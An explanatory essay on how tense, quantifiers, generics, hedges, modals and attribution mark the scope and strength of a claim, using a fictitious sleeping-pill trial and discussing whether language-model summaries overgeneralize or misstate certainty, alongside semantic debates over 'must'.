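# Tense, hedging and reported speech: how language marks the scope of a claim, and whether language models keep it

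## The scope of a claim and the words that carry it

The epistemic scope of a statement is what it commits its speaker to: which cases, which times, how strongly, and on whose word. English marks scope largely with small qualifiers, which are words or constructions that narrow a claim, such as a past-tense ending, "most", "may" or "the authors found that". Linguists and philosophers have long studied what qualifiers mean. Qualifiers also matter in practice because they are easy to lose, and people now read many findings second-hand, often in the wording of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A restatement can name the right drug and effect and still commit its writer to far more, or far less, than the researchers asserted.

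### One result in six sentences

Suppose a team gives a new sleeping pill to 120 adults with insomnia. Each of them takes the drug for four weeks and a dummy pill for another four, in random order. On average they sleep 25 minutes longer on the drug, and 80 of the 120 sleep longer on it than off it. (Both the trial and the drug are fictitious.) A writer could report the result in any of these ways:

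1. In our sample of 120 adults, sleep was longer on the drug.
2. The authors suggest that the drug may lengthen sleep in many adults with insomnia.
3. The authors suggest that the drug may lengthen sleep in adults with insomnia.
4. The drug may lengthen sleep in adults with insomnia.
5. The drug lengthens sleep in adults with insomnia.
6. The drug lengthens sleep.

The largest step is from sentence 1 to sentence 2, where the writer drops the sample and the past tense and replaces a difference ("was longer on the drug") with a cause ("lengthen"). The writer also adds "suggest", "may" and "many" to hedge the wider claim. This is the ordinary move from a paper's results to its conclusion, and there is nothing wrong with it, since a trial would hardly be worth running if we could learn nothing from it about other patients.

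The later steps remove the qualifiers that had offset the wider claim, but keep the claim wide. Sentence 3 drops "many". Sentence 4 drops the authors and "suggest", so a reader can no longer tell whose conclusion this is and has lost one of two signs of doubt. Sentence 5 drops "may". Sentence 6 drops the patients, so the claim now covers children, good sleepers and anyone else who might take the pill. An editor trimming for length could make any one of these cuts without feeling that the meaning had changed much. But a large later trial that found no effect in children would count against sentence 6 without making sentence 1 any less true.

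The claim has changed in four ways. The people it covers grew from 120 to everyone. The time it covers grew from the weeks of the trial to an open-ended present. The writer's commitment to it weakened with hedging, then strengthened to flat assertion. The person vouching for it changed from the team ("our sample") to the authors as reported by someone else, and finally to whoever is writing.

*Epistemic Modality and Knowledge Attribution in Scientific Discourse* (de Waard and Pander Maat, 2012) covers strength and voucher. It sorts the statements in biology papers by "value", which runs from lack of knowledge through hypothesis and probability to complete certainty, and by "source", the person or paper behind the statement. (A third facet, "basis", is whether the statement rests on data or on reasoning.) *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters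 and Chin-Yee, 2025) covers cases and time. It treats a move from a counted group to an uncounted one, or from past to present tense, as a broadening of the original claim. It also counts the move from a finding to a recommendation, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" turns into advice to prescribe it. That change is harder to place on the four dimensions, because a recommendation brings in costs and alternatives that a trial may never have measured, which makes it a different claim as well as a wider one. Much the same is true of the switch from a difference to a cause in sentence 2.

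A claim's scope and its strength vary independently. "The drug certainly lengthened sleep in these 120 people" is narrow and strong, while "The drug may lengthen sleep in everybody" is wide and weak. A writer who leaves out the sample therefore cannot correct the omission by adding "may", which weakens the claim but does not narrow it.

### The devices

Tense can mark the scope of a claim as well as the time of an event. "The drug lengthened sleep" describes what happened on a particular occasion, here the trial, whereas "The drug lengthens sleep" describes what the drug does in general, with no end date. The present tense here doesn't mean that the drug is lengthening anyone's sleep at the moment of speaking.

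A quantifier, such as "some", "most" or "80 of the 120", indicates how many cases have the property. A generic is a present-tense generalization about a kind with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Generic Generalizations* notes that "most ravens" or "all ravens" can answer the question "How many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot. Readers can't infer the number from the truth of a generic either. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does. Formal semanticists have long disputed why such sentences are true. Sentence 5 is compatible with the drug working in nearly all adults with insomnia or in a modest share of them.

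Writers show how strongly they commit to a claim mostly through modals and hedges. A modal is a word such as "may", "might" or "must" that relates a claim to a body of evidence. "May" leaves the claim open on that evidence, while "must" marks it as a conclusion from it. A hedge is any word that weakens commitment, such as "possibly", "appears to", "suggests" or the modal "may". De Waard and Pander Maat cite an account by the linguist Françoise Salager-Meyer, in which a hedged sentence gives "the strongest claim a careful researcher can make". The same account recognizes that writers also hedge to be deliberately vague or modest, so a "may" in a paper does not always reflect the state of the evidence.

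Attribution names the person or study that makes a claim. De Waard and Pander Maat show its effect on the sentence "Water is wet". On its own, the sentence has the writer's full agreement. In "These results suggest that water is wet", the agreement is weaker. In "Author X et al. (2010) report that water is wet", the writer has so far agreed only that the report exists. "The authors proved that" attributes a claim without hedging it, but a verb like "suggest" can do both, so its loss between sentences 3 and 4 removed both the attribution and the hedge. Some verbs commit the writer to the claim even when it is attributed to someone else. "Know" is a factive verb, which means that using it takes the truth of the embedded clause for granted, so a writer who reports that the authors know the drug works has also endorsed the claim that it works.

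When a statement has no qualifier, as in "Water is wet", readers assume that its writer accepts it without reservation. Deleting a qualifier therefore always produces a full-strength claim rather than a neutral one that leaves the question open.

### Three standards for judging a restatement

Sentence 6 may still be a reasonable claim. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that generics and present-tense claims are often warranted, and that science could not do without them. If forty more trials had found the same effect in many kinds of people, "The drug lengthens sleep" would be a fair statement of what doctors know. It would still be a poor summary of the paper about 120 adults. Being true and being supported by the paper are therefore different standards, and a third, separate standard applies to language models.

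Source fidelity means that a restatement keeps the epistemic scope of its source. Peters and Chin-Yee apply this standard, taking the original text as the baseline without asking whether its conclusions were justified. A restatement that covers more cases or times than its source is an overgeneralization. A certainty distortion is a change in expressed certainty, in either direction, during a rewrite meant to preserve meaning. Suppose the trial was well run, the result was clear, and the team wrote "The drug lengthened sleep in our sample". A summary that reads "The drug might possibly have had some effect on sleep" is unfaithful, however cautious it sounds, because a doctor who relies on it will think the result was unclear.

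Calibration compares a text with the world and ignores the source. Claims stated with a given confidence should turn out true at the matching rate:

$$\Pr(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = \beta) = \beta$$

About six in ten of the claims a writer puts at 60% should be true. This kind of calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of a single sentence, and it depends on someone turning words into numbers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration relative to a reader. In its example, a doctor reads a model's note on a patient, with a line such as "I estimate that the correct diagnosis is Condition A with 60% confidence", and then forecasts the patient's true condition. The model is calibrated relative to that doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated. A model that uses phrases like "fairly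 sure" could therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

The third standard concerns the model itself, so it requires a short account of how developers train one. In pretraining, a program gives the model a stretch of text, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", the example in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, and the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make good predictions more likely, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning on sample instructions and responses then teaches the model to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. In preference training, people compare two answers and pick the better one, a format that copes with the inconsistency of direct scores, as *Deep Learning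 for Physicists* (2026) explains. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and adjust the language model until its answers receive high rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and adds a newer stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. Nobody scores scope separately in this basic process, so a "may" survives if it was a likely next word or if the people comparing answers happened to like it.

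A finished model picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers on different tries. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use that variation to measure how sure a model is. They put the question to the model again, 20 times, and take as its confidence in the first answer the share of new answers that do not contradict it. Against this they set the decisiveness of the wording, which is the probability a reader would give the claim on the strength of the response alone. Faithful uncertainty is the match between the two. For a response with $n$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the score is

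$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{decisiveness}(A_i) - \text{confidence}(A_i)\,\right|$$

If 8 of the 20 new answers contradict the first, confidence is 0.6. A flat statement, with decisiveness 1, then scores 0.6, and a hedge that readers take to mean 60% scores 1. Hedging an answer that the model repeats every time lowers the score, as does flatly stating an answer that varies. The measure uses the stability of an answer as a proxy for confidence.

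Averages of this score can mislead because a model that always answers without hedging scores exactly its mean confidence, which is high when the questions are easy for it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore also average over ten equal bands of confidence, weighted equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, since the gap between its wording and its confidence runs evenly from 0 to 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the same banded score, with 0.5 indicating wording unrelated to confidence.

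A text can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two. For example, the sleep team overclaims by writing "The drug lengthens sleep in all adults", and a model repeats the sentence word for word in its summary. The summary is faithful to its source because it keeps the scope of the claim. But when the model is asked the same question without the paper, it contradicts the sentence in 15 of 20 answers, so the flat wording does not match its confidence. And if only a third of the claims it repeats like this are true, its flat assertions are also badly calibrated.

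Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a fixed confidence of 0.6. Suppose a model puts "there is a 60% chance that" in front of every finding it restates, and six in ten of those findings hold up. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its summaries weaken every firm source, and the phrase stays the same whether the model's own repeated answers all agree or are evenly split.

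For the remaining case, Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Suppose one of these is that the sleeping pill works for everybody. Asked to summarize the trial, the model writes "The drug works for everybody", and it gives the same answer on all 20 further tries. The wording fully matches the model's confidence, but the claim is false, as are many others the model is equally confident about. The trial paper contains nothing like it.

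Faithful uncertainty is a more realistic demand on a model than useful calibration. To be useful to a reader, calibration requires the model to separate its true statements from its false ones. Where it can't, the calibrated policy is to hedge everything equally, which tells the reader nothing about any particular answer. Faithful uncertainty only requires the model to report the uncertainty it already has, so confident errors go unmarked, as in the last case. Yona, Geva and Matias call these errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be corrected by more knowledge, which is a real limitation for anyone who wants to know whether the pill works.

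When a reader has asked only for a summary of the trial, Peters and Chin-Yee count any departure from the original's generalizations as a fault, whether or not the original is right about the drug. Attribution partly reconciles fidelity to the paper with accuracy about the drug. "According to the authors, the drug lengthens sleep in all adults" keeps the overclaim at its original strength but commits the summarizer only to what the paper contains, which the summarizer can check. Without the attribution, the summarizer would be vouching for the drug's effect.

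## Tense, quantifiers and generics in linguistic theory

Suppose 200 patients with chronic back pain take a new drug for six weeks, and it causes 130 of them to improve. A writer might report the result as "The drug reduced pain", "Most patients improved" or "The drug reduces pain". Linguists distinguish what such a sentence entails, meaning what must be true if the sentence is true, from what it only suggests to a reader who considers why the writer chose those words. Much of the caution that readers find in a past-tense result is only suggested.

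### Past tense

In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach analysed tenses in terms of three times: the time of the event (E), the time of speech (S) and a reference time (R), which is the point from which the speaker looks at the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) sets them out along a line, with a comma between times that coincide:

| Tense | Example | Order of times |
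|---|---|---|
| Simple past | The drug reduced pain | E,R — S |
| Present perfect | The drug has reduced pain | E — R,S |
| Past perfect | The drug had reduced pain | E — R — S |

All three tenses put the event in the past, but they differ in viewpoint, and this affects what a writer can say next. "I have lost my watch, but I have found it again" sounds wrong in English because the perfect ties the loss to the present. "Yesterday I lost my watch, but I have found it again" is fine.

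The simple past also needs a reference time that the reader can identify. "Chapman breathed a sigh of relief" is odd on its own, but not after "When Nixon was elected". In a trial report, the trial supplies the reference time. An editor who uses "The drug reduced pain" as a headline removes that reference time, and the sentence may then feel incomplete, unlike "The drug reduces pain".

Wolfgang Klein argued that tense locates the speaker's assertion in time, not the situation it describes. He called the relevant period "topic time" and defined it as "the time span to which the speaker's claim on this occasion is confined" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Time of speaking time of situation and topic time*). In *Moment of Change, Cessation Implicatures and Simultaneous Readings*, Altshuler and Schwarzschild discuss his example of a judge who asks a witness what she noticed when she looked into a room.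 She answers, "There was a book on the table. It was in Russian." The book is presumably still in Russian, but she uses the past tense because the judge asked only about that moment.

A negative sentence in the past tense can also be about one particular time. LibreTexts' *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance* explains that this is what someone means when she remembers on the motorway that "I didn't turn off the stove". She doesn't mean that she has never turned off a stove, or that there was some past moment when she wasn't turning it off, which is true of everybody. In the same way, "The drug did not reduce pain" reports a failure in one trial, and rewriting it as "The drug does not reduce pain" generalises the failure beyond that trial.

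On Klein's account, "The drug reduced pain" limits the writer's claim to the trial. It leaves open whether the drug is still working and whether it would work just as well in people who never took part.

Past tense can nevertheless suggest that something is over. In another example from Altshuler and Schwarzschild, a nurse asks how a boy called Scotty is doing, the doctor replies "He was anxious", and the nurse concludes that he no longer is. Their explanation assumes that a state has no first instant, so if Scotty is anxious now, he was already anxious a moment ago. "Scotty is anxious" therefore entails "Scotty was anxious", but not the other way round. The doctor was in a position to know whether the stronger, present-tense sentence was true but used the weaker one, so the nurse infers that the stronger one is false. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. It does not arise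 in the courtroom example, because the judge asked only about the past.

Whether "The drug was effective" suggests that the drug has stopped working therefore depends on the question it answers. In the results section of a paper, the topic is the six weeks of the trial, so readers don't infer this. If a patient asks a doctor "How is that new painkiller?" and hears "It was effective", the patient may well wonder what went wrong.

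Altshuler and Schwarzschild's account covers verbs that describe states, and "reduce" describes an event. But a reader can reason about "The drug reduced pain" in much the same way, because the writer could have written "reduces" and didn't. The reader can infer less than the nurse did, since she could assume that the doctor knew how Scotty was, whereas a trial team does not know how the drug works in patients it never saw. The reader may conclude that the team is not claiming the drug reduces pain in those patients, but not that it fails to.

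A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, which is the usual test for telling it from an entailment. "The drug reduced pain in the trial, and it still does" is consistent, while "130 of the 200 improved, but nobody improved" is a contradiction. Mucha (2023), in *Sequence of tense and cessation implicatures*, found experimentally that past-tense sentences about states trigger the "no longer" inference in English and Polish. Cable (2016), in *The implicatures of optional past tense in Tlingit*, notes that speakers can cancel this inference in English and concludes that it is not part of the tense's meaning. After a reporting verb, as in "The authors said that the drug was effective", the past tense may only be there to match "said", so it is even weaker evidence that the claim is limited in time.

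### Some, most and 65%

A quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. If $A$ is the set of patients and $B$ the set of people who improved, the standard definitions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{some } A \text{ are } B &: \quad |A \cap B| > 0 \\
\text{most } A \text{ are } B &: \quad |A \cap B| > \tfrac{1}{2}|A| \\
65\%\text{ of } A \text{ are } B &: \quad |A \cap B| = 0.65\,|A| \\
\text{all } A \text{ are } B &: \quad |A \cap B| = |A|
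\end{aligned}
$$

If $A$ is the set of 200 trial patients, the overlap contains 130 of them, so the sentence is true with "some", "most" or "65%" and false with "all".

"Some of the patients improved" would still be a strange way to report this trial. Its implicature comes from the same reasoning as the nurse's. "All" entails "some" (provided there are any patients), so a writer who knew that everyone had improved would have written "all", and the reader concludes that not everyone did. "Most" is also stronger than "some", so this true sentence is likely to mislead the reader into concluding that fewer than half improved. The writer could cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, most of them did", but it would be simpler to write "most" from the start.

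A quantifier leaves open what $A$ is. In the paper, "65% of patients improved" is about the 200 patients in the trial. In a news story, the same words may seem to be about everyone with back pain, despite the exact figure. Once a writer generalizes, the exact figure is riskier than "most". If the 200 were a random sample of back-pain patients, the usual 95% margin of error would put the share in the whole population between about 58% and 72%. "Most patients with back pain would improve on the drug" is true across that range, while "65% would improve" is probably not exactly right anywhere outside the trial.

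### Why generics tolerate exceptions

Generics have no explicit quantifier, such as "all" or "most". An albino raven would refute "All ravens are black" but not "Ravens are black". Generics don't simply mean "most" either. *Generic Generalizations* points out that people reject "Books are paperbacks", although over 80% of books are, but accept "Ticks carry Lyme disease", although very few ticks do. Similarly, "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false, even though every duck that lays eggs is female.

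One response is to give up counting. In his 1977 dissertation the linguist Greg Carlson treated a generic as attributing a property directly to a kind, so that "Ravens are black" has the same form as "Nevermore is black", said of a single raven. Exceptions are then no threat, because the sentence isn't about individual ravens in the first place. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, objects that this comes at a price: Carlson's theory gives no reason why eating horsemeat should be a property of the kind Frenchman when being female is not a property of the kind primary school teacher. Carlson himself later gave up the simple version. He came to favour a silent operator, usually written Gen, that relates two conditions much as "usually" does:

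$$\text{Gen } x\,[\text{raven}(x)]\,[\text{black}(x)]$$

He still thought that generics express rules, and he gave a good example. A supermarket manager raises the price of bananas from 49 cents a pound to a dollar. "Bananas cost a dollar" immediately seems true, even though every banana so far has sold at the old price. Cohen replies that if careless cashiers keep charging 49 cents, there is also a sense in which bananas still sell for 49 cents. He concludes that some generics state rules and others describe what happens. A claim about pain relief is surely descriptive, since nobody can make it true by setting a rule.

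Cohen proposes analysing descriptive generics in terms of probability. In the "absolute" reading, "Patients on the drug improve" is true if an arbitrary patient on the drug is more likely than not to improve. In the "relative" reading, it is true if that patient is more likely to improve than a member of some comparison group. "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" can therefore be true in the relative reading although few of them do. This reading also suits drug trials, which usually compare a drug with a placebo. If 20 of 200 patients improved on the drug and 4 of 200 on the placebo, the sentence about the drug would be true in the relative reading but not in the absolute one.

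Cohen adds that the probability must hold in every salient part of the group. Suppose the trial had 100 men, of whom 90 improved, and 100 women, of whom 40 did. "Most of the patients improved" is true, because 130 of the 200 did. But "Patients on the drug improve", read absolutely, is false on Cohen's account, because fewer than half of the women improved. *Generic Generalizations* reports experiments by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone that cast doubt on this requirement, since adults readily accepted generics about properties found in only one salient part of a kind. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie gives a counterexample to the relative reading. Humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals are, yet "Humans are autistic" is not true.

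Cohen also includes time in his account, evaluating a generic against all the possible futures in which the frequency stays roughly what it is over a period around the present. "The drug reduces pain" therefore commits its writer to a claim about patients who have not yet taken the drug, and this is the respect in which the sentence goes furthest beyond a count of 130.

Leslie's own theory is that generics express a default way of generalizing that people have from infancy, before they master quantifiers. By default, people generalize from a few cases to the whole kind if the property is characteristic of it or "striking", in the sense of dangerous, and if the exceptions merely lack the property instead of having a rival one. Other properties must hold for nearly every member. Her theory predicts that people will accept "The drug causes liver failure" after a handful of cases, but will need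 many more to accept a generic about a harmless side effect. It presumably also matters to her account whether the 70 patients who didn't improve stayed the same or got worse. Cohen doubts that a definition with so many clauses can explain sentences that people find so easy. In support of the theory, Leslie and Susan Gelman found that adults who hear "Most spiders shed their skin" tend to recall it later as "Spiders shed their skin", but don't add "most" to generics. If generics are the default, people may drop a quantifier without being careless.

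### The threshold model

Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, return to counting, with a twist. They let $p$ be the prevalence of a property, meaning the chance that the next member of the kind will have it. "Some" requires $p > 0$ and "most" requires $p > 0.5$. A generic requires $p > \theta$, where the threshold $\theta$ is not fixed and the listener has to allow for every value it might take. A listener who hears the generic updates as follows:

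$$L(p, \theta \mid \text{generic}) \;\propto\; [\,p > \theta\,]\; P(\theta)\, P(p)$$

The bracket equals 1 if $p$ exceeds $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. $P(p)$ is what the listener expected before hearing anything, which depends on how common the property is in comparable kinds. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the threshold lies below $p$ is $p$ itself. Summing over thresholds then gives

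$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) = \frac{p\,P(p)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prevalence that the listener expected. Hearing the generic shifts belief towards higher values without ruling out low ones.

Tessler and Goodman model the decision to endorse a generic as a speaker's choice between uttering it and staying silent. The speaker favours the option that would lead the listener to assign a higher probability to the true prevalence. With their rationality parameter set to 1, the probability of endorsement reduces to $p/(p + \bar p)$, where $p$ is the true prevalence and $\bar p$ is the mean prevalence the listener expects beforehand.

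A reader might think that new drugs for chronic back pain help 10%, 40% or 65% of patients, with the probabilities in the second column. On average, this reader expects them to help 30% of patients.

| Share of patients helped | Belief before | Belief after "The drug reduces pain" | Chance that a writer who knows this share endorses the generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
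| 65% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

For the last row, the new belief is $0.65 \times 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.43$, and the chance of endorsement is $0.65/(0.65+0.30) = 0.68$. The generic raises the reader's average expectation from 30% to about 46%, still well short of 65%. "The drug reduces pain in most patients" would have brought the reader closer to 65% because it rules out the first two rows, whereas "in some patients" rules out none.

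The same 65% can make a poor generic in another context. Suppose the drug is for mild headaches, and the reader expects such pills to help 80% of people. The chance of endorsement falls to $0.65/(0.65+0.80) = 0.45$, because the generic would raise an expectation that is already too high. The model handles the duck example in the same way (Tessler and Goodman use robins). About half of robins are female, but the same is true of almost every other animal, so "Robins are female" is uninformative and scores exactly 0.5. "Robins lay eggs" is informative at the same prevalence because many kinds of animal lay no eggs at all.

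Prevalence in this model is how common a property is expected to be, rather than how common it has been so far. If all nine Supreme Court justices happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false, because nobody would expect the next justice to have one. Conversely, "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true before any such mail has arrived. The 130 improvements are therefore evidence for the generic, but they are not what it describes. If the team had recruited only people who had already done well on a similar drug, they could report "130 of 200 improved" with full confidence and still reasonably decline to write "The drug reduces pain".

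In Tessler and Goodman's experiments, the model closely matched people's judgments of statements about kinds, habits and causes, and a version with a fixed threshold did worse. But it only models when people endorse a generic, and Tessler and Goodman grant that two generics with the same expected prevalence may support different further conclusions. For instance, people accept that dogs have four legs because they are dogs, but not that barns are red because they are barns, even though they accept "Barns are red".

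### What each wording leaves open

| Wording | Entails | Suggests | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of the 200 patients improved | 130 people in the trial got better | The other 70 did not | Patients outside the trial |
| Some of the patients improved | At least one did | Not all did, and probably not most | Any number from 1 to 200 |
| Most of the patients improved | More than 100 did | Not all did | Any number from 101 to 200 |
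| The drug reduced pain | It did so on the occasion in question | The writer is not vouching for other occasions | How many patients it helped, and whether it still works |
| The drug reduces pain in most patients | More than half of patients get relief | Some do not | The exact share, and how much relief |
| The drug reduces pain | Pain relief is a regular effect of the drug | A fair share of patients benefit | How many, how often and how much |

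A generic can be vague in several ways at once. Bowker observes in *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication* that "Mice eat cheese" doesn't specify how many mice eat cheese or how often they do, and that adding "all" specifies only how many. Similarly, "The drug reduces pain in 65% of patients" gives the proportion of patients but not how reliably the drug works in any one of them.

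The generic may describe an average rather than a share of patients. Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* discusses a psychology article titled "Americans overestimate social class mobility". The researchers had compared Americans' average estimate with the true figure, so the title is a claim about the average, not about what most Americans think. Similarly, a drug that lowered the pain scores of 60 patients by five points each and did nothing for the other 140 would lower the average score by 1.5 points. A pain researcher could fairly title that paper "The drug reduces pain", but a reader outside the field would probably take the title to mean that most patients benefit. Lemeire thinks that what a scientific generic entails depends on the aims of the discipline, which experts know and novices often don't.

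### When the present tense is right

Bowker argues against keeping findings in the past tense. Suppose that researchers ask half of a group to give up red meat, and find less bowel cancer in that half. "In this study, we found lower rates of bowel cancer" is safe, but the researchers wanted to know whether red meat causes cancer. If the study was good enough to show that it does, "Giving up red meat reduces the risk of bowel cancer" is the natural way to report what they learned. Using "most" doesn't help either, because a quantified sentence can be true by accident, whereas a generic indicates a regular connection. Bowker adds that when readers in experiments rate generic summaries as more important than hedged ones, the hedged versions may be leading them to underrate good evidence.

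Schiller (2022), in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, goes further and argues that observations support generic conclusions rather than universal ones. Seeing many black ravens justifies the belief that ravens are black, which is still true if one raven is albino, but not the belief that all ravens are black. On this view, a team that concludes "The drug reduces pain" from 130 improved patients has drawn the kind of conclusion that inductive evidence can justify, provided that 130 patients are enough and they were suitably varied.

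The objection shows that not every shift from "reduced" to "reduces" is a mistake, but the shift can still do harm. In Bowker's main example, the Swiss health official Daniel Koch said in April 2020 that "Children are not infectious" when explaining why grandparents could hug their grandchildren again. For that purpose it hardly mattered whether he meant that children never pass on the virus or that they generally don't. But people quoted him in debates about reopening schools, where many children mix and the difference matters a great deal. Bowker suggests that Koch could have said "Children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents", which is still a generic but much harder to misuse.

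Whether "The drug reduces pain" is a good enough answer also depends on the question. It is good enough for a doctor who wonders whether the drug is worth trying, but not for a patient who wants to know whether to stop taking another painkiller. The tense alone doesn't show that a summary is wrong. A critic has to know what the trial team concluded before calling the summary unfaithful. Calling it false requires knowing how the team chose the 200 participants and what other trials have found.

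## Modals and reported speech in linguistic theory

Researchers often write that a drug "may reduce pain" rather than that it "reduces pain." People who cite them then put "the authors found that" before the claim. With these additions, the claim is still about the same patients and the same effect, but they change how strongly the writer commits to it and whose claim it is.

### Possibilities and evidence

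The usual starting point for modals is the work of the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who treats them as quantifiers. "May" and "must" behave like "some" and "all", except that they range over possibilities instead of patients. A possibility, or possible world, is a complete way that things could be. Let $E$ be the set of worlds compatible with the available evidence, and $p$ the set of worlds in which the drug reduces pain:

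$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{may } p &: \quad E \cap p \neq \varnothing \\
\text{must } p &: \quad E \subseteq p
\end{aligned}
$$

"The drug may reduce pain" is true if the drug reduces pain in at least one possible world compatible with the evidence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a murder inquiry, where "John must have been the murderer" is true if John did it in every world compatible with the evidence, and "John might have been the murderer" is true if he did it in at least one.

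Factors other than evidence can also determine the set of worlds. In "John must go to jail", the relevant worlds are those in which people do what the law provides. Kratzer calls whatever determines the set a "conversational background", and speakers usually leave it unstated. Someone who copies a modal sentence from one text into another can therefore change the claim by accident. Suppose a team wrote in 2015 that its drug may reduce pain, and five large trials have since found no effect. A writer who repeats the sentence word for word today has changed the body of evidence behind "may", and has probably turned a true claim into a false one.

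"May" is a very weak word on this account. If the evidence is inconclusive, "The drug may reduce pain" and "The drug may not reduce pain" are both true, and a later trial that finds no effect doesn't refute either. The linguist Kai von Fintel and the philosopher Anthony Gillies illustrate this with a dialogue in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!* (2010). Alex says that it might be raining, Billy opens the curtains and tells her she was wrong, and Alex can fairly reply that she only said it *might* be. Readers usually take a "may" in a paper to mean more than "not ruled out", though it would take experiments to find out how much more. On a drug leaflet, "may" often describes variation between patients rather than missing evidence. "This drug may cause nausea" normally means that it does so in some patients, so a faithful paraphrase would replace "may" with a quantifier.

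### Is "must" weaker than a plain statement?

If $E$ contains the worlds compatible with what people know, it includes the actual world, since nobody can know something false. "It must be raining" should therefore entail "It is raining". But if someone asks where the keys are, "They must be in the kitchen drawer" inspires less confidence than "They are in the kitchen drawer". The linguist Lauri Karttunen pointed out this problem in 1972, and most semanticists concluded that "must" is weaker than the simple account predicts.

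Kratzer weakens "must" by ranking possible worlds, which she needs to do anyway to handle rules. *Modality and Language* gives the example of a city that bans double parking and fines offenders. Robin has double-parked, so "Robin must pay a fine" seems true. But nobody double-parks in a world where everyone obeys the bylaws, so nobody pays a fine there either. The sentence is true only if we start from worlds in which Robin has already double-parked and pick those that otherwise fit the bylaws best. When "must" marks a conclusion from evidence, Kratzer ranks worlds by how normal they are, and the conclusion has to hold only in the most normal ones. If the actual world is an abnormal one, "It must be raining" can be true on a dry day.

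Von Fintel and Gillies think this confuses weak evidence with indirect evidence. Billy can't say "It must be raining" while watching the rain. She can say it when people come in with wet umbrellas, even if she knows rain is the only possible explanation. Similarly, someone who knows her ball is in box A, B or C, and has found A and B empty, can conclude "So it must be in C" with complete certainty. She can't say that if she opened C first and saw the ball. In each pair the speaker is certain both times, but she can use "must" only when she had to work the answer out.

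They also argue that "must" behaves like a word at the top of its scale. Alex can weaken a claim by saying "I only said it might be raining", but "I only said it must be raining" is as strange as "I only ate all of the cookies". And "It must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds like a contradiction, which it wouldn't if "must" left room for doubt.

Their own account keeps the simple definition of "must" and adds a condition. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the speaker has directly, by observation or from a trustworthy report. $E$ is then the set of worlds in which every fact in $K$ holds. "Must $p$" is appropriate only if no single fact in $K$ settles whether $p$. With the umbrellas, $K$ contains two facts:

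1. People are coming in with wet umbrellas.
2. Their umbrellas would be wet only if it were raining.

Neither fact settles the question alone, but together they entail that it is raining, so "must" is both appropriate and true. When Billy looks out of the window, "It is raining" is itself in $K$, and "must" is out of place. (Von Fintel and Gillies also offer a second definition of "settles", and are happy with either.)

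Daniel Lassiter replied in 2016 with examples from the web, such as a car seller who writes that the mileage "must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". He also ran an experiment about a raffle with 1,000 tickets, of which Bill holds one. Of the participants, 58% agreed that Bill must not have won, and 92% of a different group agreed that it was possible that he had. If a single group had answered at these rates, at least half of it would have accepted both sentences. Von Fintel and Gillies object in *Still going strong* (2021) that no participant judged both. They cite a later experiment by Ricciardi and colleagues in which the same people judged both sentences and the result did not hold up. They explain the car seller as someone who first ignores remote possibilities and then considers them again. People also accepted "Bill must not have won" more often than "We know that Bill did not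 win". Von Fintel and Gillies attribute this to loose talk, as when we say "The villagers are asleep" even though the baker is up.

Theorists still disagree about "must". Del Pinal, in *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals*, describes a rival family of theories in which "must" requires high probability instead of truth in every open world. Goodhue (2017), in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, argues that speakers can use "must" only for what they don't know, whether or not their evidence is indirect. A man who has cooked the whole dinner and checked each dish can't say "Dinner must be ready", but a friend who was minding the stove and isn't sure whether he planned a salad can. Von Fintel and Gillies object that "Yes, it must be" is a good answer to "Do you know if it's raining?". Mandelkern, in *What ‘must’ adds*, accepts that "must" is linked to indirect evidence but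 derives the link from general principles of conversation. Much of the debate depends on how people judge single sentences, and von Fintel and Gillies admit that the reviewers of their 2021 paper did not share several of their judgments.

Suppose a paper says "No other treatment had changed, so the drug must have reduced the pain", and a summary says "The drug reduced the pain". The summary has lost the sign that the team inferred the effect. It has also raised the certainty, but only if "must" is weak. All these writers agree that "must" is odd from someone who is looking straight at the rain, so it is safer to read "must" as a sign of inference than as a sign of lower certainty.

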